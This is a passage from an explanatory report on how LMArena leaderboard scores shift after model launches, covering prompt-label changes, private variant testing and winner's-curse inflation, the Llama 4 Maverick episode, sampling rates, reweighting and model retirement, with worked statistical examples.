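The new labeller would therefore halve the share of instruction-following prompts even if people asked the same things. LMArena gives this as the main reason for the drop in that category. By the same calculation, the switch would increase the share of hard prompts by a fifth, for example from 31% to 37%, so part of the apparent rise in that category may also come from the labels. The declines in maths and creative writing are more likely to be real, because the two labellers hardly differ on those categories.

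The test didn't cover coding, a category that had included prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks. In October 2025 Arena tightened its rule for coding to fix this and applied the new rule to old votes too, which made the category smaller. Programming is still a large part of what people send. Jung and colleagues, who sorted the prompts by another method, classified about 30% as programming and software development.

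### Image requests on leaderboards for text

On 26 August 2025, Arena added Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed "nano-banana", to its leaderboards for creating and editing images. The model attracted many people who wanted pictures, and some of them asked for pictures in parts of the site where models could answer only in text.

Arena first noticed the problem on its vision leaderboard, which ranks models on questions about images that users upload. On 2 September it began using a language model to find requests for new images and remove them from the calculation. On 8 September it started filtering them out of the text leaderboard too.

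When a voter asks text models for a picture, the vote compares two failures. One model may apologise while another describes the picture it would have drawn, and a preference between them is weak evidence of how well either answers ordinary questions. These votes could not raise Nano-banana's own scores, because it competed on other leaderboards. The episode shows that a release can change the prompts, but we can't tell from Arena's changelog which text models benefited, because it gives no figures for the votes removed or the effect on scores.

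The filter worked because a request for a picture is easy to recognise as a mistake. But if a new programming model attracted thousands of ordinary coding questions, Arena would have no reason to remove them.

### Earlier answers in later votes

On 27 May 2025, Arena officially launched a new interface that lets people continue a conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models and shows both the answer that won the previous round. If the voter chose "tie" or "both are bad", each new model gets the previous answer from its own side. A model may therefore have to continue from a competitor's answer.

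About 70% of votes are the first in their conversation. LMArena compared scores from these votes alone with scores from all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model. It also noticeably lowered the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The change didn't consistently favour newer models, since o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were about two months newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

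To find out why the Gemini models lost ground, LMArena looked separately at battles in which the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model. In those battles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less between the first and second votes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. LMArena suggests that Gemini models do better when they continue text from their own family.

Selection could produce the same pattern. If a Gemini model has just won, the topic and the voter's taste probably suit Gemini models, so the next Gemini model has a better chance whatever text it receives. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one model the same user messages while varying which company's model wrote the earlier answers. For OpenAI's models, restricting the earlier answers to the same family gave mixed results.

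Under either explanation, the new interface could lower a Gemini model's score even if the model, its first-round results and the voters stayed the same. Anyone following a Gemini model released that spring could have mistaken the decline for a fading novelty effect. Comparing only first-round votes from before and after the interface change would have avoided this mistake.

### Battles drawn from direct chats

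Arena also lets people chat with a single model. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of these direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. On 12 May it started counting the votes from these battles. It planned to add the votes from March to May gradually over the following month, and warned that some scores would shift slightly.

Unlike the usual prompts, the prompts in these battles come with an earlier conversation. They are also more often long, hard, about coding or full of explicit requirements, which favors models that are good at such work. Arena reported this shift but did not try to remove it. The shift is arguably an improvement if these prompts are closer to how people use AI models.

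Arena did correct two biases that it found in the new votes. People tended to prefer the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier part of the chat came from the same company. Arena added a term for each to the Bradley-Terry fit on four leaderboards, including the one for text. In outline:

log-odds that the left model wins = a − b + p + s

Here a and b are the models' scores. The term p applies only to battles from direct chats and accounts for the preference for the left side. The term s accounts for the advantage a model gets when the conversation contains text from the same company. It is positive if that text helps the left model and negative if it helps the right one. The fit estimates p, s and the scores from the votes.

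Without the second correction, a new model could have gained from its own popularity. Many people open a direct chat to try a model that has just come out. When the site turns some of these chats into battles, the earlier answers come from that model's company, which would help the model if it appears in the battle. The correction removes this advantage on average, but some may remain if the effect is stronger for certain companies, as the Gemini results suggest it could be.

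The new battles also have no ties. People can skip the vote, but Arena doesn't use skipped votes. Ties pull scores together, so having fewer of them spreads scores out. In the earlier example, a model that won two-thirds of decisive votes was 83 points ahead when 70% of votes were decisive. If a fifth of all votes now come from direct chats and are always decisive, its lead grows to 90 points. Gaps across the whole leaderboard would widen in the same way, even if people preferred the stronger model just as often as before.

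### Do prompts change when a model is released?

Prompts also change gradually, even without new features. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts into 12 periods and measured how similar the periods were, with a maximum score of 1. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, while earlier prompts scored 0.54 on average against those from a later period. In a small sample they read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and include more formatting instructions.

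To test whether this matters for a model's performance, they trained two copies of the same small model, one on prompts up to an earlier period and one on prompts up to the test period. GPT-4o judged the two copies' answers to prompts from the test period. The copy with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, a gap of about 30 Elo points. The gap tended to grow with the time between training and test.

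The average loss rate of 73% comes mostly from models trained on prompts from other user groups or regions, which lost about 88% of the time. Changes in the prompts can't fully explain those losses. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike (a similarity of 0.61) than prompts from different periods, yet models trained on another group's prompts lost twice as often as models trained on prompts from another period.

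If large commercial models behave the same way, a new model has an advantage because its training data are closer to what people currently ask. The advantage would shrink as prompts changed and competitors trained on newer data. This would look like a novelty effect even if voters had no preference for novelty. But the study used small models and an AI judge, so the effect on Arena's votes could be much smaller.

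*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) comes closer to linking changes in prompts to model releases. It followed 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and tried GPT-4 when it became available. The way they phrased their requests had almost stopped changing by their last sessions with GPT-3.5, but after the switch it changed about as much as it does when people first explore an AI model. These people chose to switch and knew which model they were using, whereas Arena's voters don't know which models they will get. The way people phrase requests may also have little effect on which of two models wins.

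There is therefore some evidence that releases change prompts, but none that the change generally raises a new text model's score. Arena uses a "preliminary" tag to warn that scores may shift after a public launch, but it doesn't predict whether they will rise or fall. A new model would score higher if launch-week users tested it on the skills its maker advertises, but it could score lower if they sent trick questions.

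Researchers could measure the effect by holding the prompt mix fixed. For each week after a release, they would calculate a model's win rate separately for coding and other prompts, then combine the two using the same shares every week. In the example of models A and B, suppose coding makes up 50% of prompts in launch week and 25% later. A's overall win rate falls from 52.8% to 50.0%, but with the coding share fixed at 25%, it is 50.0% in both periods. If some decline remains in real data, a change in the coding share didn't cause it, though the prompts within a category may still have changed.

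This method requires the same labeller throughout and many votes. The data Arena released in July 2025 include the time, category and full text of each prompt, but they contain only about 360 votes per model per week. With so few votes, the margin of error for a weekly score is about 35 points, far too wide to detect a launch advantage of 10 points.

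## Private testing before launch and the Llama 4 case

Companies test unreleased models on Arena under code names, sometimes many at once, and then decide which one to publish. A launch score can mislead when the company advertises one model's score and releases another, as Meta did in April 2025. It can also mislead when the company releases the model it tested, if it chose that model partly because of lucky early votes.

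### One name, two models

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417, high enough for second place. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta did not release. According to *Llama 4*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, people soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended instructions.

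Within days Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the model dropped from second place to fifth, so style explained only part of its high ranking.

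In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected. Arena promised to update the rules and add the released model to the leaderboard. By 12 April the released model ranked 32nd, though The Decoder cautioned that many of the models ranked between the two versions had nearly the same score.

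Arena's rules had not forbidden customised versions, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But readers could not tell from the name that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that users saw uneven quality because services had not yet set the model up properly, and he denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. In a later interview, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

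Arena rated two different Llama 4 Maverick models, an experimental version that ranked second and the released version, which ranked 32nd a week later. A chart that plotted both as a single line would appear to show a large launch advantage, even if the voters and prompts had stayed the same. More votes would not have fixed this, because the experimental version could have kept its high score indefinitely. The only remedy is to make sure that the rated model is the one released.

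### How choosing the best score overstates it

Suppose a company submits two identical copies of a model whose true score is 1400, and by chance one scores 1406 and the other 1395. If the company releases the first copy, its score is 6 points too high, even though every vote was genuine and voters saw the same model that was released. This is best-of-N selection with N equal to two. The overstatement is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

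The size of the overstatement depends on how noisy the scores are. Against equally strong opponents, each decisive vote is like a coin toss, and the standard error of a score is about

standard error = 347 / √(number of votes)

With 3,000 votes this is about 6.3 points. If all N variants are equally good, the best of their scores is too high on average by

overstatement = standard error × e(N)

where e(N) is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

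| Identical variants tested | Overstatement with 1,000 votes each | Overstatement with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Testing more variants soon adds little to the overstatement. With 3,000 votes per variant, going from 10 variants to 50 raises it by only 4 or 5 points. Collecting fewer votes has a larger effect, as every figure is about 73% higher with 1,000 votes per variant than with 3,000.

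Singh and colleagues give a higher figure of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants. They approximate e(N) as √(2 ln N), which is accurate only when N is extremely large.

Votes cast after the release don't have this bias, because the company has already made its choice. If the 3,000 early votes stay in the fit, adding 3,000 new votes cuts the 14-point overstatement to about 7 points. After 9,000 new votes, the early ones make up a quarter of the total, and the overstatement is about 3.6 points. The published score has by then fallen by almost 11 points, even though voters' opinions of the model haven't changed.

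This looks just like a fading novelty effect unless an analyst fits the fresh votes separately.

### Meta's 27 private variants

To estimate the extent of private testing, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

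A model can be wrong about who made it. For example, some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by name. The researchers also had no access to the private scores, so they could not check whether Meta chose the highest-scoring variant.

Singh and colleagues found indirect signs that private testing began earlier. On 14 November 2024, a Gemini model from Google took first place on the leaderboard. A version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and Google retook the lead a day later with a second Gemini model. The researchers consider it unlikely that one company could top the leaderboard twice in about a week without testing several variants in parallel.

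The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them.

Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had left out the confidence intervals, which were ±27 points for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower one, which Arena gives as 1054. A gap of 15 to 17 points is roughly one standard error, so two identical models will often differ by that much. Intervals this wide imply roughly 600 to 1,200 votes per copy against evenly matched opponents, far fewer than 3,000.

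The test shows that a company able to discard the lower score could use ordinary noise to rank four places higher than it would with the lower-scoring copy. It doesn't reveal a fault in how Arena measures models.

A second test used two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. If their intervals were about as wide as the small model's, the 38-point gap would be a little over two standard errors, and at least some of it would probably be real.

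### Eleven points or a hundred

Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing and reported that trying ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points. In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points, even after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The estimates differ so much because they measure different things.

In the simulation, each variant's true score is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, and the company picks the highest. For the best of ten to be 100 points above the mean, the distribution needs a standard deviation of about 65 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, argues that this choice of distribution alone determines the result. The note also describes a different simulation, which starts from real Arena data and submits identical models, so any gain must come from luck.

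Arena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table above. Ties could explain most of the difference, because a tie counts as half a win, so it adds less noise than a decisive vote. If 30% of votes are ties or rejections, the standard error falls from 6.3 points to 5.3, and the rating of the best of 50 identical variants is about 12 points too high.

A standard deviation of 65 points seems high for versions of the same model. Two such versions would differ by 73 points on average, more than twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. An appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 and an average difference of 30 points. That is closer to the 38-point difference between the two versions of Aya Vision 32B, though one pair is very little evidence.

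In practice, variants differ in quality and their scores also contain noise. When a company picks the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the chosen score exceeds the average variant's true score for both reasons:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Total lead over the average variant | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 points | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 18 points | 7 | 11 |
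| 10 | 27 points | 19 | 8 |
| 20 | 47 points | 43 | 4 |

The total rises as the variants differ more, but the part due to luck shrinks, because the highest score usually belongs to a variant that really is better when the differences are large. Luck determines which variant scores highest when they hardly differ.

Only the part of the gain that comes from luck biases the score. In the bottom row, voters really do prefer the released model to the average variant, by 43 points, so new votes will remove only the other 4 points. In the simulation that gives 100 points, the company sees the true scores without noise, so the whole gain is real and none of it would fade after launch.

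Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the whole gain a bias, which "does not vanish" with more votes. They are comparing companies rather than released models. In another of their simulations, a company whose variants are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing several while the rival submits only one. The competition is unfair if Arena lets only some companies test several variants, but the winner's score can still accurately measure the model it released.

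Arena denies favouring anyone. It says its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, and that any company may submit as many variants as the site has room for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The Decoder reported that Arena also thinks it is good if private testing helps companies choose variants that fit what millions of people prefer.

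### Better on Arena or better in general

Whether private testing is good depends on how well Arena's votes represent what people want elsewhere. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was good at winning votes, but Meta released a different version. A company that picks variants by their Arena scores may end up with a model that pleases Arena's visitors but is no better at anything else.

Private testing also gives companies training data, because Arena shares the conversations from each test with the company that ran it. When Singh and colleagues increased their private variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

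To test how much such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena conversations. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
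|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena's prompts but did not improve the MMLU exam score. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment can't predict how many human votes a model would gain. That is a fair criticism of the size of the effect. MMLU isn't an ideal comparison either, because training a model to give better answers in conversation often leaves its exam results unchanged. Neither test shows whether people outside Arena would prefer the version trained on Arena's data.

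Unlike a lucky score, this kind of advantage would last through the first new votes, because the model would really be better on Arena. It could still fade later if the prompts moved away from those the company had trained on.

### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

Arena knows how many variants each company tests, but readers usually don't. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing evidence of an advantage.

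Without hidden testing, a lead is statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test if it exceeds 1.64 standard errors. If the company picked the best of 27 variants, any of the 27 scores could have been high by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 27, which raises the threshold to 2.90 standard errors. For two Arena models with 3,000 evenly split votes each, the required lead grows from about 15 points to 26. The top model's actual lead in November 2026 was 7 points.

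Bonferroni's correction is often too strict because it doesn't account for how similar the variants are. Versions of one model tend to get the same benchmark questions right and wrong, so a lucky set of questions raises all their scores, and picking the best version inflates the score less. Yang and Chen find that 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how strongly the related variants' scores are correlated.

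That correlation is hard to determine even for models that anyone can examine. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 across all questions, but 0.46 for a combined score that gives both tests equal weight. The versions agreed less on maths, and GSM8K contributed 91% of the random error in the combined score because it has about a tenth as many questions as MMLU. The combined score's correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated each MMLU subject as a block instead of treating every question separately.

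Luck is probably less correlated between variants on Arena than on a fixed benchmark. Each battle has its own prompt and voter, so a run of favourable votes for one variant does not raise the next one's score. Counting 27 variants as 27 separate chances may therefore be more accurate on Arena.

Yang and Chen then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their benchmark results. They looked at 394 cases in which a model ranked directly above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming no private testing. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

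Hidden testing could therefore change the verdict in only three cases. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, which would remain significant with up to 11 hidden variants under Bonferroni's correction. With 27 variants, it would remain significant only if the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 under more cautious assumptions about other unknowns. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-place model led by 3.01 standard errors, which remained significant with 27 variants under every correction tested. A large lead can remain significant despite a lot of private testing, but most small leads aren't significant even without it.

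### Correcting the winner's score

A leaderboard also selects among public models by sorting them. If several models are about equally good, the top one is probably there by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) developed a correction for this in *SOTA or Luck?* and applied it to 14 benchmarks.

One of them was SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 programming tasks. The researchers drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 models on this smaller set. They then subtracted the top model's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the smaller set. The average difference over 5,000 draws measures how much ranking inflates the top score. They scaled this average down because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.

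Two models shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered their scores to 78.3%. Of the 13 new records on this benchmark in 2025, 7 beat the old record by less than that difference of 0.9 percentage points. Across the random draws, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place model came first 26.4%. Xu and colleagues place 13 models in a top group whose order the benchmark can't determine.

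Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test the correction, the researchers ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's first score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Arena could apply the same idea to its votes, but the method corrects only for the models included in the analysis. If a company has already picked the luckiest of its private variants, that luck remains in the score. However, luck affects an Arena score less as new votes come in, whereas a fixed benchmark reuses the same questions, so a lucky score can stand for years.

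### Arena's rules on anonymous testing

Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, still sets no fixed limit on the number of private variants. Arena gives each variant its own anonymous label and tests it until its rating is stable, unless the company withdraws it first. Arena then privately gives the company the result and removes the variant from the site. Once a company has released a model and Arena has begun testing it, the company can't stop the test or keep the score secret.

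Several rules now address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a leaderboard score shortly before a release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The public must get access within two weeks, and Arena must have access for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released version. Differences are easiest to spot when a model's weights are published, as Maverick's were, because outsiders have less to compare when a model runs only on its maker's servers.

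The rules do less about best-of-N selection. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to mark a developer's scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena now labels every score from an anonymous test as preliminary until there are "enough" fresh votes, but doesn't say how many. After 2,000 fresh votes, the score of the top scorer among 50 identical variants would still be about 9 points too high if the calculation included 3,000 early votes.

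Arena could remove this error on the day of release by dropping the early votes, but the score would be noisier. With 3,000 early and 3,000 fresh votes, the standard error is about 4.5 points if Arena keeps them all and 6.3 if it uses only the fresh ones. Keeping them all overstates the score by 7 points in the same example, so the noisier score would be better.

Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit each company to, for example, three variants in testing at a time. Arena's current policy includes neither rule. If a company tests three identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the highest score will be about 5 points too high, and the limit would still let the company test three new variants every month.

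Arena first responded to the study by saying, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly". Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a company can look at all its scores before deciding which model to release. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores. Even the number alone would be useful, because a reader who knew that a score was the best of ten variants, each with 3,000 votes, could work out that luck in the selection had added no more than about 10 points on average.

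## How often new models are sampled, and when old ones are retired

After a model is released, its score still depends on which opponents the site gives it and when. Arenas tend to show a new model more often than others because its score is uncertain until it has enough votes, and because visitors want to try it. Suppose a site has 100 active models and collects 10,000 votes a day. If it picks models evenly, each appears in 200 battles a day, and a new model needs 15 days to collect 3,000 votes. If the new model appears in 10% of battles instead, it needs three days.

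Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and for user experience. The April 2026 version gave extra battles for new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment. The current version omits the example but would still permit the practice. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

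### Sampling rates in early 2025

Singh and colleagues define a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles that include it. Between January and March 2025, the highest daily rate for a single model was 34% at both Google and OpenAI, 22% at xAI, 17.9% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka.

These figures are maximums, so typical rates were lower. The maximums are also noisy, because the researchers had only about 5,800 battles, or about 65 a day if they collected them evenly. In a day's 65 battles, a model with a true rate of 20% can easily appear at 10% or 30%, and the highest of many such measurements is usually above the true rate. This noise could exaggerate the differences between companies, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 3% and 34%.

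In its reply, Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience. It disputed the claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data and put their share at 40.9%. Most of that disagreement comes from different definitions of "open". In the revised paper, 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and another 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7%, which adds up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

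### Choosing the most informative battles

An operator that cared only about accurate scores would pick the pairs about which it still had most to learn. This is adaptive sampling, in which earlier votes influence which models meet next. Arena's founders proposed such a rule in their 2024 paper:

chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair has, and v measures how much those votes vary. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what it would be after one more vote. The site therefore favours pairs for which another vote would reduce the error most. A pair with 100 votes comes up about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000 votes and the same v.

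Under this rule, a new model gets many battles at first and fewer as its votes accumulate, without anyone having to decide that it is no longer new. Extra battles for leading models don't taper off like this. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using the rule and urged it to do so.

Adaptive sampling doesn't bias a Bradley-Terry fit if each model has one fixed score. The site chooses each pair using only votes it already has, so the next vote is still a fair test of the two models. The fit can combine votes from frequent and rare pairs without correction.

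### Giving frequent pairs less weight

In July 2025 Arena introduced an improved form of reweighting, which gives each battle a weight inversely proportional to how often battles of its kind appear. Suppose a new model has met its predecessor 600 times and a rival 200 times, and the predecessor and the rival have also met 200 times. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Count the votes for each pair: 600, 200 and 200.
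2. Divide each vote by its pair's count, so that a vote from the first pair counts a third as much as any other.
3. Fit the scores to the weighted votes. Each pair now has the same total influence.

The disadvantage is that the 1,000 votes in this example give only about as much precision as 771 votes spread evenly over the three pairs, so the margin of error grows by about 14%. Arena reported that its intervals widened after the change, which produced more ties in the ranking.

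Arena states in its policy that, because of reweighting, the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. This is correct if every model has one true score that never changes, but then the scores would be unbiased without reweighting too. Reweighting matters when a single score per model can't reproduce all the results, because a model's fitted score then depends on which opponents it is compared with.

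### Votes between related models

New models often meet their own predecessors, and these are the battles in which one score per model works least well. Bakshi and colleagues examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (a − b)

For unrelated models k is 1. If k is higher for related models, the better one wins more often than the scores predict. The researchers call such votes more decisive. They sorted the pairs by their models' origins before looking at any votes, and estimated k for each kind of relation:

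| Relation between the models | k, 2023–24 votes (95% range) | k with ties as half wins | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. For example, results against shared opponents imply that Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 cast.

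The economist Gerard Debreu described the likely reason in 1960, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Listeners who compare near-copies can concentrate on the few details that differ, so the slightly better one wins fairly consistently. When the options have little in common, personal taste matters more and the results are closer to even. In the 2025 data, votes were more decisive between models whose answers were worded more alike. Once the researchers accounted for wording, knowing which models were related added almost nothing in the 2025 data, though it still added something in the 2024 data.

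The estimate for versions is based on only 17 pairs, and the 2025 data contain a thirteenth as many votes, too few to establish each multiplier separately. Voters also called ties more often between versions of one model (44% of battles) than between unrelated models (35%). Arena counts a tie as half a win, so the middle column of the table is the most relevant to its scores.

Launch timing could have produced a false result here. If a new version met its predecessor mainly in its first weeks and other models later, a change in voters or prompts in between could make the votes between the two versions look unusually one-sided. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran several checks:

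- When they gave each model a separate score for every week, so that they compared results only within the same week, the multiplier for versions was 1.36.
- When they dropped each model's first four weeks, it rose to 1.64.
- For 387 pairs of unrelated models that had joined within 14 days of each other, the multiplier was 0.99, so being new at the same time did not make votes more decisive.
- The share of a pair's votes that came from launch periods made no difference either.

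Heavy sampling at launch therefore doesn't explain the effect. But the checks concern how one-sided the votes are, and a model could still have the same launch advantage against every opponent.

### How the choice of opponents moves a score

Suppose a rival's score is 0 in log-odds and the predecessor's is 0.10, and both have so many votes that a newcomer can't move them. The new model's log-odds against the rival are 0.30. A single score would put its log-odds against the predecessor at 0.20, but with a k of 1.37 they are 0.274. Judged only by its battles with the predecessor, the new model belongs at 0.374. Judged only by its battles with the rival, it belongs at 0.30. The fit settles in between, at a point that depends on how much weight each opponent has:

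| Weight on battles with the predecessor | New model's lead over the rival |
|---|---|
| 20% | 54.7 points |
| 50% | 58.5 points |
| 80% | 62.4 points |

Raising the weight from 20% to 80% lifts the new model's score by about 8 points, even though voters' preferences haven't changed. If ties count as half wins and k is 1.19, the increase is about 4 points. If the site later shows the predecessor less often, an unweighted score falls again, which could look like a fading novelty effect. If the new version is worse than its predecessor, extra battles between the two lower the new version's score instead.

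Reweighting works well against this problem. In this example, if each pair has equal weight, the predecessor counts for 50% no matter how often the site shows it. On a leaderboard where the new model has 100 opponents, the predecessor counts for 1% and adds only about 0.1 points. The score still depends on which models are in the pool, because a company with many models on the site has many related pairs.

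The effect on the real leaderboard was also small. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relations between models, scores in the 2023–24 data moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so the related pairs had little influence. In the 2025 data, a correction based on the similarity of the answers moved some scores by up to 21 points, with the largest changes for models whose answers were unlike those of other models.

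The error matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two versions to within about three percentage points. When the estimate came from votes against other opponents instead, an error of about 2.5 points remained no matter how many votes the site collected.

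### Reweighting pairs doesn't reweight dates

When a site shows a model most often at launch, a large share of the model's votes come from that period. Suppose a model appears in 10% of battles for four weeks and in 2% for the next 48. If traffic is steady, the first four weeks supply 29% of its votes for the year, compared with 8% at a constant rate. A 20-point launch advantage lasting those four weeks would then leave the model's score at the end of the year about 6 points above its later level, compared with 1.5 points at a constant rate.

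Heavy launch sampling can therefore prolong a launch advantage in the published score. Weighting votes by each pair's total doesn't correct this if the site showed the model more often against all its opponents, because launch votes then make up the same share of every pair's votes. To correct it, the site would have to divide each vote's weight by the pair's probability of being selected at the time. Each vote from the first four weeks would then count a fifth as much as a later one, and the launch period would again make up 8% of the total weight.

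Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) use weights of this kind in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* to estimate the scores that would fit best if all pairs of models met equally often. They prove that, with enough votes, their confidence intervals for these scores are valid even if real win rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve and earlier votes influenced which models met. Without the weights, two sampling policies can produce different rankings from the same voters, and collecting more votes doesn't remove the difference.

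The proof requires that the selection probabilities settle down over time, that none fall below a fixed minimum, and that the prompts and the voters' preferences come from a distribution that doesn't change. Drift breaks the last condition, so the weights can stop heavy sampling from exaggerating a launch advantage but can't remove the advantage from the score.

Dividing by a small probability gives a few votes a great deal of influence, which makes the scores noisy. Sargent and colleagues reduce the noise with a second AI model that predicts how people would vote:

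1. The AI judge predicts the votes on a large collection of prompts for which no human votes exist.
2. On prompts with human votes, the method measures how far the judge's predictions differ from them and corrects for the difference.
3. It decides separately for each pair how much to rely on the judge. An uninformative judge gets a weight near zero.

With enough data, scores that use the judge are at least as precise overall as scores from human votes alone. In simulations with invented data, an operator could cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision, because it needed fewer random battles between expensive models.

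More precise rankings would be useful. In October 2026, the leading model on Arena's maths leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th, given the uncertainty in the votes.

However, a judge can't replace human votes entirely. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if a pair's chance of selection falls towards zero, no well-behaved method can keep halving the error in the pair's estimated win rate each time the total number of votes quadruples, as would usually happen. Retiring a model reduces that chance to zero for every pair that includes it.

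### Retiring models while the prompts change

Singh and colleagues report that by April 2025, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, which they call "silently deprecated". Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired. Counting both listed and silent retirements, Arena had retired about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

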